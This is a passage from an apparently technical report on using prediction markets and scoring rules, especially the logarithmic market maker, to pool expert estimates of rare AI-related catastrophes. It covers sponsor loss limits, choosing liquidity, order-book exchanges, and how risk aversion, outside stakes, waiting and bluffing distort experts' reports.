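The final 2% in the example could be C's private opinion or a summary of what all three experts know. If C ignored the earlier reports, the result depends on who reported last, and it would have been 4% if B had gone last.

But C may have considered why A and B reported what they did. An expert is more likely than the sponsor to know whether their own evidence is independent of the evidence behind the earlier reports or comes from the same paper, and has a financial incentive to judge this correctly. A market scoring rule can therefore avoid the averaging problem.

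Hanson calls the estimate settled once nobody wants to change it without new information. At that point, each expert would report roughly the same number if paid by an ordinary scoring rule. If the deadline arrives while experts are still disputing the estimate, their reports might differ.

Even a settled estimate can miss what the experts collectively know. In Conitzer's example, two people each see one of two random bits and are asked whether the bits match. Similarly, suppose two companies run AI agents that will clash unless both use the same version of a protocol. Each company knows its own version and thinks the other is equally likely to be using either of the two versions. Together they know whether there will be a clash, but each alone puts the chance at 50%. If the estimate starts at 50%, neither company has a reason to change it.

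The example works only if the first company thinks the second is equally likely to be using either version. If it thought the second had a 51% chance of using one of them, its report would be slightly above or below 50%, and the direction would reveal which version the first company was using. The second company could then report with certainty. In practice, people may not notice a one-point move or may misinterpret it.

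Ostrovsky identifies which questions avoid this trap. A question is "separable" if, whatever the experts' shared starting beliefs, at least one expert might hold information that would change their own estimate for as long as the answer remains uncertain. For separable questions, the reports converge on the value implied by everyone's pooled information in every equilibrium (a situation in which no expert could do better by changing strategy alone), even with only a few experts who act strategically. For other questions, the reports can fail to reach that value under some shared starting beliefs.

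The proof uses an imagined outsider who sees only the reports. If the outsider remained unsure forever, some expert could always expect to profit from another revision, and a profit-seeking expert would eventually make one. Ostrovsky leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists in the basic version of the game, where later payments are not discounted.

A contract that pays in exactly one fully described state of the world is always separable. A contract on "An AI system causes $10 billion of damage" pays in many different states, so it isn't guaranteed to be separable. The theorem also assumes that the experts start from the same beliefs and can keep revising without limit. The first assumption is harder to accept for AI risk, because experts disagree about much more than the latest evidence.

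*Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers* (Sethi and Vaughan, 2016) simulates experts who hold on to different beliefs, dislike risk and have limited money. For a range of preferences, the last report comes close to an average of the experts' beliefs, weighted by their budgets. The average also includes the sponsor's starting estimate, weighted by the sponsor's worst-case loss, which is about $461 in the running example. If experts with a combined $461 all believed 3%, the estimate would settle near 2%. The sponsor could then estimate the experts' average by removing the starting estimate's share, but a rich expert would still count for more than a poor one who knew more. The order in which experts arrive also has some effect on the last report.

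### Against other ways of asking a group

The best field test comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run between 2011 and 2015, whose organisers randomly assigned over 1,300 forecasters to one of two play-money markets. One was a double auction, where traders post offers and deal with each other, and the other used a logarithmic market scoring rule. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over 147 questions, the market scoring rule had an average squared error of 0.211, on Brier's scale from 0 to 2, against 0.245 for the auction. Its advantage was greatest soon after a question opened and tended to be larger on questions with few traders, as Hanson had predicted, although the link with trader numbers was weak.

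In the next season, the market scoring rule was about as accurate as team polls, in which forecasters discussed questions with teammates and an algorithm gave more weight to those with good records. The errors were 0.215 for the market and 0.203 for the polls, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing better forecasters made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Groups of forecasters who had ranked in the top 2% had errors of 0.173 in the market and 0.156 in the polls, with less than a third as many participants. Half the tournament's questions lasted under 82 days, so the results are little evidence of how well either method would estimate a 1% risk over several years.

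Experts can also react to each other through a Delphi process, in which they give anonymous estimates, see a summary and revise, usually for several rounds. *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) tested a paid version on groups of three Caltech students. Each student saw a few flips of biased coins, and the group estimated the chances for another flip. Students reported five times and saw the group average after each round. Everyone then earned the logarithmic score of the final average, so nobody could profit by misleading the group.

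With eight possible outcomes, the average error was 0.418 for the Delphi version, 0.527 for the market scoring rule and 0.696 for the double auction. With two outcomes, the market scoring rule did worst, at 0.419 against 0.266 for Delphi. Neither difference between Delphi and the market scoring rule was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the clearest result is that the double auction did poorly on the harder, eight-outcome task.

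Healy and colleagues point out that one bad final revision spoils the group's answer under a market scoring rule. In their two-outcome task, the last report under this rule was the group's estimate, and it was worse than average in 18 trials. In the Delphi version, the last individual report was worse than average in 28 trials, but the group's estimate was an average of the reports and was worse than average in only 8. A sponsor could reduce this danger by leaving time for corrections after every revision.

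A drawback of Delphi is that the sponsor pays every participant for the same final average. If ten experts moved the running estimate from 1% to 2% and the event occurred, the sponsor would owe them $693 in total, ten times what it would owe under a market scoring rule with the same b.

### Sharing the evidence itself

In all of these methods, experts share information mainly as numbers. Conitzer analyses a more direct approach. Experts report their evidence, the sponsor calculates the probability it implies, and each expert earns the amount by which their evidence improves the score, given the evidence already reported. This would solve the protocol example at once, because each company would state its version. Conitzer doubts that the approach is practical, since a mechanism would have to turn any statement in ordinary language into a probability.

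Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose leaving that step to the experts by attaching a chat to a play-money market. In their example, three possible explanations each start with a probability of one third. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so together they have proved the first, but each alone gives it a 50% chance. If they can exchange only probabilities, their final probability for the first explanation depends on how much they assume their evidence overlaps. It is 100% if they assume no overlap, 50% if they assume complete overlap, and about 69% under one assumption in between. If they post what they know in the chat, they reach 100% whatever they assumed.

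Evidence in the chat also shows the sponsor why the estimate changed, which a regulator would need to know to justify a decision. In Osipov and Osipov's design, a random draw weighted by the final price decides who wins, so participants profit by persuading the others. Osipov and Osipov argue that the market can reach an equilibrium in which people share what they know and trade as if the truth would decide the outcome. But a participant who has bet on "yes" has a motive to post only the evidence for "yes", and the design relies on others to rebut it. Some of the best-informed people on AI risk, such as employees with confidential test results, might be unable to post anything.

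## The logarithmic market maker and what it can cost

Experts can use a market scoring rule without stating a probability. The sponsor can run the logarithmic version, or LMSR, as a program that buys and sells shares, each of which pays $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. An expert who thinks an outcome is more likely than its price implies buys shares in it. This raises the price, which serves as the shared estimate of the outcome's probability.

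### Prices from a formula

The program keeps a count of the shares it has sold in each outcome: q₁ for the first, q₂ for the second, and so on up to q_N. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give the cost function as

C(q) = b ln[exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(q_N/b)].

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises with that outcome's count, its derivative with respect to qᵢ:

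pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / [exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(q_N/b)].

The prices are always positive and add up to 1, so one share of every outcome costs exactly $1, the same amount the bundle is certain to pay.

To open the running question at 1% with b = $100, the sponsor enters 459.5 imaginary "no" shares and no "yes" shares. An expert who then buys 70.3 yes shares pays $1.02, the increase in C, and raises the price of yes to 2%. If the event occurs, the shares pay $70.33, for a profit of $69.31; otherwise the expert loses the $1.02.

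The first of those shares costs about 1 cent and the last about 2 cents, for an average of 1.44 cents. Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, show why the program should charge for each small part of an order at the current price. An expert who believes the probability is 2% then expects to gain by buying until the price reaches 2 cents. If the program instead charged the final price of 2 cents for every share, the order would cost $1.41, and that expert would only break even on average. The expert would do better to stop buying earlier, so the price would never reach the expert's belief.

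*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes an LMSR market in which AI traders with £1,000 each take turns. A risk-neutral trader who considers only the current round does best to stop trading at what the paper calls the "myopically optimal price".

Buying shares and revising a report are the same bet. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b ln(pᵢ) = qᵢ − C(q). Suppose an expert's trade changes the counts from q to q′ and the prices from p to p′, and outcome i then occurs. The expert receives q′ᵢ − qᵢ from the new shares and has paid C(q′) − C(q), so the profit is

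[q′ᵢ − C(q′)] − [qᵢ − C(q)] = b ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ).

This equals the payment for changing the report from p to p′ under the sequential rule, so a trader still gains nothing by splitting a purchase into pieces.

### Betting against a rare risk

A yes share and a no share together always pay $1, so selling yes at 2 cents is the same as buying no at 98 cents. A sceptic who wants to bring the running estimate back from 2% to 1% buys 70.3 no shares for $69.31. The shares pay $70.33 if the event does not occur, for a profit of $1.02, but the sceptic loses the whole $69.31 if it does.

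These are fair odds for a 2% risk, and any contract that pays $1 if a rare event happens has them, whatever mechanism sets the price. But they give the two sides very different expected returns. An expert who believes the risk is 2% when the price is 1% expects to gain 39 cents on a stake of $1.02, a return of 39%. An expert who believes the risk is 1% when the price is 2% expects to gain 31 cents on $69.31, a return of 0.45%.

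Lost interest makes the sceptic's position worse. If the market has four years to run and a safe investment elsewhere earns 4% a year, that investment would return 17% in total. A "no" share bought at 85.5 cents would return the same, so even someone certain that nothing will happen would have no reason to bet against a price below about 14.5%, unless they expected to sell the shares sooner. Deposits that earn a return, as Hanson suggests, would remove this obstacle but would not reduce the stake.

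Suppose a careless buyer spends $14.08 on yes shares, which raises the price from 1% to 14%. Sceptics would have to spend $263.91 to bring it back to 1%, and would make a total profit of $14.08 if they were right. If deposits earn no interest, sceptics have little reason to make this trade. A price of 14% could then mean that experts are worried, or that one person was and nobody found it worthwhile to trade against them.

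The problem grows as the estimate falls. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% puts $230.26 at risk to win 90 cents. Lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% puts the same amount at risk to win 9 cents. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) lists as a practical drawback of the LMSR that the money needed to push a price towards 0 or 1 grows without limit. For most questions this is a minor problem that matters only when the price is extreme, but the price on a question about an AI catastrophe may stay near 0 for as long as the market is open.

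### What the sponsor can lose

The sponsor's loss is what the program pays out minus what it took in. By the same arithmetic as for a single expert, if outcome i occurs the loss is

b ln(final price of i / starting price of i),

as *LOPMM* (2026) derives for a market that opens at any set of prices. The final price can't exceed 1, so the loss can't exceed b ln(1/p), where p is the price at which the true outcome started. If all N outcomes start at the same price, the cap is b ln N whichever of them occurs.

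The sponsor's expected loss is greatest if the experts become certain of the answer before trading ends. The sponsor then loses b ln(1/pᵢ) with probability pᵢ, so the expected loss is −b[p₁ ln(p₁) + … + p_N ln(p_N)]. Hanson identifies this as b times the entropy of the starting prices, a standard measure of uncertainty. The table shows these limits for a yes-or-no question with b = $100. The last column applies if the starting price is the true probability.

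| Starting price of yes | Largest loss if yes | Largest loss if no | Largest expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $69.31 | $69.31 | $69.31 |
| 10% | $230.26 | $10.54 | $32.51 |
| 1% | $460.52 | $1.01 | $5.60 |
| 0.1% | $690.78 | $0.10 | $0.79 |

A question about a rare event costs the sponsor little on average but a lot in the worst case. The sponsor could cut the maximum loss from $460.52 to $69.31 by opening the market at 50%. But if the sponsor already believed the probability was 1%, the first expert to report 1% would collect $68.31 whenever the event didn't happen, despite telling the sponsor nothing new. Hanson notes that sponsors minimise their expected payments by starting from their own beliefs.

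The expected loss figure is accurate only if those beliefs are. If the market opened at 1% and the real chance was 5%, the largest expected loss would be $23.98, not $5.60. The $460.52 cap holds even if everyone is wrong about the risk, so it is the safer number to budget with.

The sponsor's average loss is smaller if the experts stop short of certainty and their closing prices are correct. In the example of a move from 1% to 2%, it is 39 cents.

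Who receives the $460.52 also matters. Suppose forecasters have moved the price from 1% to 2% when the event happens, and trading is still open. Their share of the sponsor's money is $69.31. Whoever reads the news first can buy yes shares until the price is close to 100% and collect nearly all of the other $391.20. About 85% of the subsidy would then go to people who traded on news of the event rather than to those who predicted it. A sponsor could instead cancel all trades made after the event began, if the start can be clearly defined in the rules. Defining it would be easy for a sudden attack on a power grid, but much harder for damage that built up over months.

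*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) observes that designers have focused on limiting the total loss and paid little attention to how it is spread over prices and time. It proposes a market maker whose expected rate of loss, as a fraction of its funds, is the same at every price. Among designs with the same total expected loss, this one has the lowest worst-case relative loss rate. An even rate also makes it easier for the sponsor to schedule spending by adjusting the market's depth as the deadline approaches.

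### Choosing b

A sponsor with a fixed budget B can use the cap on losses to calculate the largest b it can afford. If the least likely outcome starts at probability p, that b is B/ln(1/p). When p is 1%, this is B/4.6, so a budget of $1 million allows a b of about $217,000. When p is 0.1%, the same budget allows about $145,000.

Most of a $1 million budget is held in reserve in case the catastrophe happens. With b at $217,000, an expert who discovers that the chance of catastrophe is 2% rather than 1% expects to earn about $850, and few people would spend a month investigating AI failures for that amount.

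The sponsor can also choose b based on the price of research. To make the same discovery worth $50,000 to an expert, b would have to be about $12.8 million. The sponsor would need nearly $59 million in reserve, although its expected loss would be at most about $715,000. A government or a large insurer could set aside that much, but a foundation might struggle to justify locking up $59 million for several years when it expects to spend less than $1 million of it.

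If b is too small, careless trades outweigh informed ones. A $10 trade that lifts the estimate from 1% to 10.4% when b is $100 lifts it only to 2.0% when b is $1,000, and to 1.1% when b is $10,000. To keep a careless $10 trade from moving the estimate by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, the sponsor must accept a maximum loss of about $46,000.

Besides putting more of the sponsor's money at risk, a large b gives the sponsor's starting estimate more weight in the final price, as in Sethi and Vaughan's simulations. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, 2017) separates three sources of error in a market price. Sampling error arises because traders have noisy information, and it vanishes as their number grows. Market-maker bias comes from the pricing formula. Convergence error arises because prices may still be changing when someone reads them. A larger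 b increases the bias but lets prices settle after fewer trades, and adding traders doesn't remove this tradeoff.

The right b depends on how many people will trade and how much money they will bring, and the sponsor has to guess both before opening the market. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* describes this as a serious obstacle for sites where users create their own questions, since no single b suits every question. A sponsor with one important question can at least ask the likely participants beforehand how much they expect to trade.

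### Other market makers with a cap

Any proper scoring rule can run as a market maker, and the sponsor's maximum loss can be read from the bowl-shaped curve that defines the rule. The loss is measured from a straight line that touches the underside of the curve at the starting probability. If the answer is yes, the sponsor can lose at most the gap between the curve and the line at a probability of 1. If the answer is no, the limit is the gap at a probability of 0. Both limits are finite if the curve has a finite height at each end and the line isn't vertical, so many designs have bounded loss.

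Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2011), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, show that well-behaved market makers have to belong to this family. They ask for five things:

- splitting a purchase doesn't change its total cost;
- every share has a definite price at all times;
- buying a bundle of shares never lowers its price;
- no purchase guarantees a profit;
- traders can move prices to match any belief.

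A market maker that meets these conditions must charge for trades using a convex cost function. The LMSR is one example.

Chen and Vaughan found that these market makers are also learning algorithms. LMSR prices follow the same formula as the weights in Weighted Majority, a method for learning which of several advisers to trust, with each trade treated as a training example. The sponsor's worst-case loss sets a limit on how far the algorithm can fall behind the best adviser.

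The quadratic rule has the most attractive loss cap for long lists of outcomes. In Hanson's scaling, a sponsor who starts N outcomes at equal prices can lose at most (b/2)(1 − 1/N), which is less than b/2 for any N. With b = $100 and 1,000 outcomes, the cap is $49.95, compared with $690.78 for the LMSR. Unequal starting prices can raise the quadratic cap, but it stays below b. With the same b, the cap is $98.01 for a yes-or-no question that starts at 1%.

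The sponsor gets less for this money when the risk is rare. On a yes-or-no question, each share traded moves a quadratic price by the same amount, which is half a percentage point when b is $100. Selling two yes shares takes the price from 1% to zero. Another sale would make it negative, so the program has to refuse trades that the LMSR would accept. Moving the estimate from 1% to 2% also takes only two shares, and the buyer's profit if the event occurs is $1.97.

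Another way to build a market maker is to base its prices on a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each amount of money and so determines the market maker's attitude to risk. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen 2012) studies market makers that set prices so that a tiny trade leaves their expected utility unchanged. An exponential utility function gives the LMSR. Agrawal and colleagues reach a similar result by treating the sponsor as an investor who weighs each order against the worst case. They show that the LMSR's implied attitude to risk expresses how much the sponsor will pay to learn that its starting beliefs were badly wrong.

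A logarithmic utility function produces the constant-product market maker, familiar from cryptocurrency exchanges. It holds yes shares and no shares, and accepts any trade that keeps the product of the two quantities the same. To quote 1% for yes, it might hold 460.52 yes shares and 4.65 no shares. Wang and Yu give the matching proper scoring rule, −k√((1 − x)/x), where k sets the scale and x is the probability given to what happened. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* reports that modern consumer platforms favour this design, partly because many users find it easier to understand than the LMSR.

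The table compares the three designs, each scaled so that a sponsor who starts the price at 1% can lose at most $460.52. The expert's gain is the average profit of someone who believes the probability is 2% and moves the price from 1% to 2%.

| Design | Shares to move 1% to 2% | Shares to move 50% to 51% | Expert's expected gain | Largest expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant-product | 138.5 | 1.9 | $0.81 | $9.21 |
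| Logarithmic | 70.3 | 4.0 | $0.39 | $5.60 |
| Quadratic | 9.4 | 9.4 | $0.05 | $4.65 |

More shares mean a deeper market, where a trader can bet more before the price moves. The constant-product design is the deepest near 1% and the shallowest at 50%, while the quadratic design is the deepest at 50% and the shallowest near 1%. Chen proves that, for a given worst-case loss, no market maker is deeper than another at every price.

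For a risk near 1%, the constant-product design gives traders about twice as much incentive as the LMSR with the same reserve, at a higher expected cost. But it penalises a sponsor more for starting too low. If the starting price falls from 1% to 0.1%, the cap on the sponsor's loss more than triples, while the LMSR's rises by half. Traders could also easily move the constant-product price if bad news took the estimate towards 50%, just when a regulator might be relying on it. The LMSR is also better for questions with several parts, because a bet on one part disturbs the others as little as possible.

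### Depth that grows with trading

All of these designs fix the depth in advance. A sponsor might prefer a shallow market at first, so that a few small trades can move the price, and a deeper one once many people are trading. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) reports a result by Othman and colleagues that a market maker can't have all three of these properties: a total cost that doesn't depend on how traders split their purchases, prices for a full set of outcomes that always add up to $1, and depth that increases with the number of shares sold.

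Othman and colleagues dropped the requirement that prices add up to $1. In their liquidity-sensitive version of the LMSR, b rises in proportion to the shares sold, and the prices add up to more than $1. The surplus works like a fee and can offset some of the sponsor's loss. But a "yes" at 2 cents and a "no" at 99 cents don't define a single probability, and the gap matters most when the risk is only 1% or 2%. The sponsor would have to rescale the prices and accept that traders who disagree with them only slightly will stay away.

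Other designs tie depth to the volume of trading, including sales. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) adapts this idea to a variant of the quadratic rule. The adaptive version still gives nobody a guaranteed profit, but according to the paper, more work is needed to justify its use. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* that depth of this kind never falls. Heavy trading in the first week could therefore make prices slow to move for years.

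Nueve and colleagues instead blend several market makers of different depths and adjust the weights after every trade, favoring deep ones when trades are moving the price too much and shallow ones when the possible payout is growing too large. The sponsor's maximum loss is roughly the largest loss cap of any market maker in the blend, plus a term that grows slowly with the number of market makers.

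Changing the weights changes every price, so a trader could profit from the change alone. To prevent this, the program adds a fee, which Nueve and colleagues compare to an insurance premium. Because of the fee, very small trades may lose money even when the trader is right. The researchers have tested the design only in simulations. For an AI-risk question with a few experts and long quiet periods, a fixed b that the sponsor can explain in one sentence may be the better choice.

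### Exchanges without a sponsor

The largest prediction markets run order books, a form of double auction, instead of using any of these formulas. They include Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved as an exchange in 2020, and Polymarket, which settles trades on a blockchain. With an order book, the exchange takes no position, so it has no worst-case loss to cap.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the exchanges chose order books. Subsidizing every question would be too expensive for a site with thousands of them. Traders and their programs can change their quotes when news arrives, whereas a cost function follows a fixed formula. US derivatives rules are also written for order books. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book.

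*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sensibly argues that an algorithmic market maker is worth its cost when there are few people to trade with, but not once there are enough traders to quote prices to each other. A question about an election attracts that many traders, but one about the failure rate of a single company's safety tests probably won't.

Polymarket's records suggest how traders cope with the danger of leaving offers standing. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) examined 738,393 Polymarket trades, made over about 24 hours, on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next five minutes. Ordinary traders lost $66,700, while the accounts that regularly posted offers made $45,300 after fees. Over 90% of that profit came from holding shares until the question resolved, and the rest came from buying and selling before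 then.

Zang and colleagues infer that these accounts keep their offers outside the range to which news could plausibly move the price, and profit from people who overpay. In their model, informed traders therefore get little from the order book and trade with an LMSR instead if one is available. Zang and colleagues can't test that prediction with their data, since Polymarket has no LMSR, and five-minute Bitcoin bets are very different from bets on AI catastrophes. But traders making offers should be at least as cautious on a question where a single leaked test result could multiply the price by ten. If the best offers were to buy yes at half a cent and sell it at 4 cents, the sponsor would learn only that the market's estimate lay somewhere in between.

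Order books also handle questions with several outcomes poorly. Exchanges usually give each outcome its own yes-or-no book, and nothing forces the prices to add up to $1. In 16,036 such events on Polymarket, Zang and colleagues found that the more outcomes there were, the more it cost to buy yes on all of them, even though the full set always pays $1. Their estimate implies the set costs about 10 cents more with ten outcomes than with two. Nearly all the increase came from the gaps between buying and selling prices, and it disappeared when they counted only books whose latest trade was for at least 100 shares. An LMSR sells the full set for exactly $1 and needs far less money in reserve than a separate book for each outcome.

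A trader's profit also measures different things in the two systems. An expert who believes 2% and buys 70.3 yes shares from the market maker pays $1.02, because the price rises as the expert buys. On an exchange with plenty of shares on offer at 1 cent, the same purchase would cost 70 cents. Gu and colleagues prove a general formula for bets sized in this way. The expected profit is the expert's advantage over the market in accuracy, plus a bonus for disagreeing with the market, minus the cost of moving the price. With the market maker, the last two terms cancel exactly, so only accuracy earns money. On an exchange where the purchase doesn't move the price, the expert keeps the bonus, which is 31 cents here.

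As a result, people can make money on an exchange with a wrong forecast if it is on the same side of the price as the true probability. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the price is 50%, the true probability is 60%, and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market is, but gains 10 cents on average for every yes share bought at 50 cents. With an LMSR and b = $100, the same forecaster would push the price to 90% and lose $29 on average.

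Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard of AI trading agents on which every agent lost money, although several had forecast more accurately than the market. They then tested ways of sizing bets, using 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models and past prices from Kalshi and Polymarket, and assumed that the bets wouldn't have moved those prices. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but still made a simulated return of 16.8% with bets based on the quadratic rule. The best performer, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more accurate than the market and returned 38.9%, but over two thirds of that return came from the bonus for disagreement.

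They also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days, and it finished with $360.67. The return of 80% falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades, so a few bets account for most of the gain. The researchers say a trial this small can't show that the agent is reliably profitable. A sponsor recruiting experts on AI risk should therefore be wary of exchange winnings as a credential and ask to see the forecasts.

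## How experts can gain by misreporting

The proof that honest reporting maximizes an expert's expected payment assumes that the expert is risk-neutral, reports once, acts alone, can afford the bet and has no other interest in the estimate. Few experts on AI risk meet all these conditions, and several of the violations do more damage when the risk is rare.

### Risk aversion and loss aversion

Under an ordinary scoring rule, a report of 50% pays the same whether or not the event occurs. Experts who dislike risk therefore move their reports towards 50%, giving up some expected payment to bring the two possible payments closer together. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves this for yes-or-no questions under any well-behaved strictly proper rule that treats the two answers alike. As a result, these experts will report a higher probability for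 a rare risk than they believe.

For the logarithmic rule, they give an exact formula, which applies to experts whose risk aversion doesn't change with their wealth:

reported odds = (believed odds)^(1/(1 + αb)).

Here α measures risk aversion. It is about 1/$10,000 for someone who would only just accept a coin flip to win $10,000 or lose $5,000. If that person believes the risk is 1%, the best report is 1.05% when b is $100, 1.5% when b is $1,000 and 9.1% when b is $10,000. For it to be worth $50,000 to discover that a 1% risk is really 2%, b would have to be $12.8 million. At that level, the best report for the same person, still believing the risk is 1%, is 49.9%. Raising b to encourage research therefore also increases the distortion.

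Experts misreport more when the list of outcomes is longer. If b is $10,000 and the sponsor splits the 1% catastrophe into ten kinds with a 0.1% chance each, the same expert's reports for the ten kinds add up to 24%.

In a market scoring rule, the safe choice is to leave the current estimate alone, so risk aversion keeps reports near that estimate instead of pulling them towards 50%. By the same arithmetic, an expert who believes the probability is 2% when the current estimate is 1% will raise the estimate to 1.9% if b is $1,000, but only to 1.4% if b is $10,000. For rare risks, this error is much smaller than the one caused by a pull towards 50%, provided the sponsor's starting estimate was sensible.

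Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, also moves reports towards 50%. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam measured the effect with 183 students. In each of 20 rounds, the students gave the probability that a random number would fall in a stated range, so the researchers knew the right answers. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a report of 50% guaranteed €12, while other reports could pay from €3 to €15. About 40% of reports were exactly 50%, and on average reports were 12 percentage points too close to 50%.

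The researchers then used earlier estimates of how loss-averse people typically are to change the rule so that payments fell less far below €12. Reports of exactly 50% dropped to 10% of the total, the average bias almost vanished, and the average error fell from 12.9 to 7.9 percentage points. Tailoring the rule to each student's measured loss aversion worked no better than using one correction for everyone.

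Under the adjusted rule, an expert who is neither risk-averse nor loss-averse can now gain by exaggerating. In a test of loss aversion, 7 of 50 students chose as such a person would. A sponsor could centre the rule on 1% instead of 50%, but the experiment didn't test that, and its stakes were tiny compared with the sums that might fund AI research.

Paying experts in lottery tickets, which Hanson mentions, avoids the need to estimate their attitudes to risk. With a prize of $1,000 and a minimum report of 0.1%, an expert's chance of winning could be 1 + ln(x)/6.91, where x is the probability the expert gave to what happened. An expert who reports a 1% chance of catastrophe would have a 99.9% chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe and a 33% chance if there is one. Since the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, even a very cautious expert does best by maximising the chance of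 winning, which means reporting honestly.

This argument assumes that people take probabilities at face value, and many don't. The incentive is also small, since an expert who believes 1% but reports 0.1% lowers their chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth about $2. Lottery payment also works badly when experts report in turn. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* cites a proof by Dimitrov and colleagues that any sequential mechanism that can handle every degree of risk aversion must offer expected profits that shrink exponentially as the number of traders grows.

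### Stakes outside the payment

An employee of an AI company may own shares that fall when the public estimate of AI risk rises. Suppose each extra percentage point costs the employee $1,000, or $100,000 per unit of probability. Call that figure s. An employee who believes p and reports r now maximises the expected score minus s × r, and the best report satisfies

p − r = (s/b) × r(1 − r).

For small risks, r is roughly p/(1 + s/b). The table shows the result for an employee who believes the risk is 1%, along with the most the sponsor could lose in a market that opens at 1%.

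| b | Employee's best report | Sponsor's largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.01% | $4,605 |
| $100,000 | 0.50% | $460,517 |
| $892,000 | 0.90% | $4.1 million |
| $10 million | 0.99% | $46 million |

b must be about nine times s to keep an expert's report within a tenth of their belief. Averaging ten experts' reports would reduce each expert's influence on the estimate to a tenth, so the b needed for each would also fall to a tenth.

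A fixed threshold can create a stronger temptation. Suppose a regulator will block a product if the estimate reaches 0.5%, and the block would cost the employee $10,000. If the employee believes the risk is 1%, reporting just under 0.5% lowers their expected score by only 0.19% of b, so b must exceed $5.1 million to make honesty worthwhile. A market opening at 1% would then need nearly $24 million in reserve to offset one employee's $10,000 incentive.

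It would be cheaper to ask experts to declare their holdings and then exclude or discount those with large ones. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) suggests aiming for something more modest than complete honesty, a mechanism in which outside interests give nobody a reason to take the particular actions the sponsor wants to prevent.

In a market, other experts can profit by correcting a false report, but they may be slow to do it. Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect on prices after 60 days, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. The effect lasted longer in markets with few traders and little activity, as most markets on AI risk probably are. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large, biased trader among others who partly follow the price, and argues that we can no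 longer assume that traders are too small to move prices or that others will quickly reverse a manipulation.

### Waiting and bluffing

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) notes that a market scoring rule rewards an honest report from an expert who ignores what others will do next. An expert who considers what others will do may prefer to wait. Whether waiting earns the expert more depends on how the experts' evidence is related.

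Suppose two experts run separate tests. Each test raises an alarm 50% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 5% of the time if it isn't. The results are independent given the outcome, so someone who knew whether the catastrophe was coming would learn nothing about one test from the other. The estimate starts at 1% and b is $100. An expert whose test raised an alarm expects to earn $12.51 by reporting at once and $11.40 by waiting for the other expert to report first.

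Under the logarithmic rule, an expert's expected earnings from a piece of evidence, averaged over the results it might show, are b times the difference between how uncertain the result was beforehand and how uncertain it would still be to someone who knew the outcome. Other experts' reports reduce the first uncertainty. If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, those reports leave the second unchanged, so waiting reduces the expected reward, and reporting honestly at once is an equilibrium.

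Now suppose that a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail. Each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other, and each expert knows about one of them. An expert who knows that a safeguard will fail can raise the estimate from 1% to 10% and expect to earn $14.45. If the other expert reports first, the expected gain is $23.03, because the second expert can then work out whether the catastrophe will happen. Both experts would like to report second, so the estimate may stay at 1% until just before the deadline. Many AI risks could have this structure, with one team knowing about a model's weaknesses and another about the defences around it.

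A sponsor can discourage waiting by reducing b over time. In the safeguards example, cutting b by 38% after the first report would be enough. These reductions don't raise the cap on the sponsor's loss. But experts who learn something late then have less reason to report it, which is a serious problem for a question that stays open for years.

Bluffing means reporting falsely to mislead others and then correcting the estimate at a profit. Suppose the estimate is 1% and an expert who believes 10% first lowers it to 0.5%. A second expert takes this as evidence of lower risk and lowers it to 0.2%, and the first then raises it to 10%. With b = $100, the first expert makes $321.89 if the event occurs. That is $91.63 more than the expert would have made by going straight to 10%, and the second expert loses the same amount. If nobody follows the bluff, the first expert's two moves together pay the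 same as one honest revision, so the expert gains nothing by bluffing.

People also try to mislead traders with information published outside the market. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe a 2017 poll by an unknown pollster, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock leading US senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, shares in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. One political scientist thought the poll's creators mainly wanted to fool the press, and only secondarily to make money.

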